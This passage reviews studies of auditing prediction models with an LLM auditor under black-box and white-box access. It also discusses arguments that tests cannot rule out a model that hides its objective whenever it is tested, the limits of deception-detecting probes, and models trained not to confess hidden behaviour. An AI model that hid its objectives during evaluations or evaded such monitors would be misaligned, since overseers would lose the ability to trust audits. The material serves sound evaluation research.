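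Computation made much more difference than access. When the auditor had the weights in its prompt but no calculator, it became unreliable on networks with 3,457 weights. The auditor also declined most of the audits unless it was told to make reasonable assumptions and give a best estimate, arguing correctly that the task was underspecified.

Three successes in three runs are weak evidence that the two kinds of access are equally good. This result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 44%, using Liu and Yang's method for confidence intervals. The 12 black-box successes in recovering planted relationships are stronger evidence, but every run succeeded under both conditions, so a harder task might still show a difference.

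The theory also predicts that access to gradients would make little visible difference here. The networks had 11 or 20 inputs, so an auditor could estimate a gradient from 12 or 21 predictions, each of which takes a tiny fraction of a second to compute. An auditor can request predictions for thousands of patients in one use of the calculator. Liu and Yang report that runs on planted and null networks took a median of 13 minutes and 7 to 15 uses of the calculator, but these figures don't show how many predictions each condition needed.

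They mention another study, of networks for planning radiotherapy, in which an auditor with no calculator and a limited number of queries did worse than one that read the weights. The two results are consistent if black-box access is a handicap mainly when queries are scarce. The choice of auditor also matters. A plain program with access only to predictions found the group of women farmers in under a second, though it placed the age limit at 70 instead of 65, and the people who wrote it already knew what form the flaw took.

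### A blinded test on models of real patients

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026), the same researchers moved to real data from a trial of stroke treatments. They trained four kinds of model to predict two outcomes, then made three flawed copies of each of the eight models. One copy underestimated risk for a certain group, another reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the third had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary point. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, with access only to its predictions and without knowing whether it was flawed.

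It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs on flawed models. All three misses came from the same model, in which the reversed risk factor had the smallest effect of any in the test. Because the three runs on each model always agreed, the 72 runs count as 24 independent results, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99% for the detection rate. A program written to detect these flaws found all 24.

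Liu and Yang also gave the auditor the weights of two neural networks, for six runs in all. Both networks were clean, so these runs did not test whether weights help find flaws. Liu and Yang scored how closely the auditor's description of a network matched its predictions, where 1 is a perfect match. The average score was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without them.

Repeating the white-box condition on the flawed copies would have required a different design, because the tool added the planted flaws to each model's predictions, not to its weights. An auditor reading a flawed copy's weights would not have seen the flaws, just as an auditor reading a language model's weights does not see a separate filter.

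Access to the weights would also have given no useful gradients for half of the models, because two of the four kinds make predictions that change only in steps and so have zero gradients almost everywhere. The prompt listed 25 inputs, few enough for an auditor to test each one separately.

The auditor had to rely on its own knowledge of the risk factors' real effects to recognize the reversed ones as errors, whereas the program received a list of established risk factors. The prompt also named the three kinds of problem to look for, so the test does not show how well the auditor would find an unexpected kind of flaw.

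The planted flaws affected a larger share of inputs than the trigger sets considered earlier. Even the rarest flaw changed the predictions for about 1% of patients, so a random sample of 300 patients would include at least one affected patient with 95% probability. The high success rate is therefore no evidence that black-box queries can find a flaw that affects one input in a million.

The auditor reported many other problems. Of 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the predefined check. Most of the failed reports described real but small effects, and 15% of the checkable reports described something that later checks did not find in the model. In 21 of 24 runs on clean models, the auditor listed at least one problem. When a model had a planted flaw, the auditor usually listed it first, but a long list alone does not show whether a model is seriously flawed.

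### Whether tests of behaviour can support safety claims

Liu and Yang conclude from their simulations that an audit of this kind would not require a vendor to disclose its weights. But Seth and Sankarapu, who examine 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments, argue that many call for companies to provide evidence of properties such as the absence of hidden objectives. No number of passed tests can distinguish a model without a hidden objective from one that hides its objective whenever someone tests it.

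This argument extends the trigger-set bound to a trigger set that contains no test inputs. It holds only if the model can always recognise a test. An evaluator can prevent this by replaying inputs from real use. Even with replayed inputs, a very low failure rate may be too high, because a hidden objective could matter on a single occasion.

Seth and Sankarapu compare the access that each instrument seems to presume with the access that outside evaluators usually get. In each of the seven cases they examine most closely, the available access is insufficient for at least one claim. The comparison depends on their judgement of what a law's wording presumes, and a company may be able to comply without proving claims that strong.

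They also concede that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower properties with moderate consequences, such as bias between groups or robustness to specified changes. Such tests can also show that a model has a capability, because one success is enough. They do not think interpretability is mature enough to replace behavioural tests. They propose adding certain kinds of internal evidence, such as comparisons of a model before and after training, to existing voluntary arrangements.

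Output-only testing has practical advantages. An evaluator can put the same questions to models with different architectures and compare the results, whereas tools for reading activations usually need fitting to each model. The tests require no secure room or supervision by the developer's staff, so more groups can repeat them. The weights stay with the developer, which reduces the risk of theft.

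Output-only tests can also cover the whole system that people use, including its filters. Privileged access would spoil some of these tests. Brundage and colleagues give the example of protections that should detect when someone splits a harmful task into innocent-looking parts across several accounts. An evaluator testing these protections has to look like any other customer, and can't learn from the model's weights whether the company's monitoring works.

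None of these advantages shows that a hidden objective is absent, and internal evidence has its own limits. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which linear probes on a model's activations caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. Suppose 100 of 100,000 replies are deceptive. A probe with those error rates would catch nearly all of them but would also flag about 1,000 honest replies, so only about one in eleven flagged replies would be deceptive. Like the trigger probe discussed earlier, such a probe also depends on known examples and can miss kinds of deception unlike them. It also can't detect deception that the test prompts don't elicit.

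The benchmark of 56 models leaves open whether internal evidence helps. The white-box tools did worst on the models with the stronger training against confessing, but those models hid only their knowledge of the behaviour. All of them still showed the behaviour when prompted in suitable situations, so an auditor could in principle find it from outputs. Seth and Sankarapu are concerned with models that behave normally throughout an audit. Testing their claim would require models whose flaw is in the weights but never appears in the audit's outputs, and auditors who all lack the training data.
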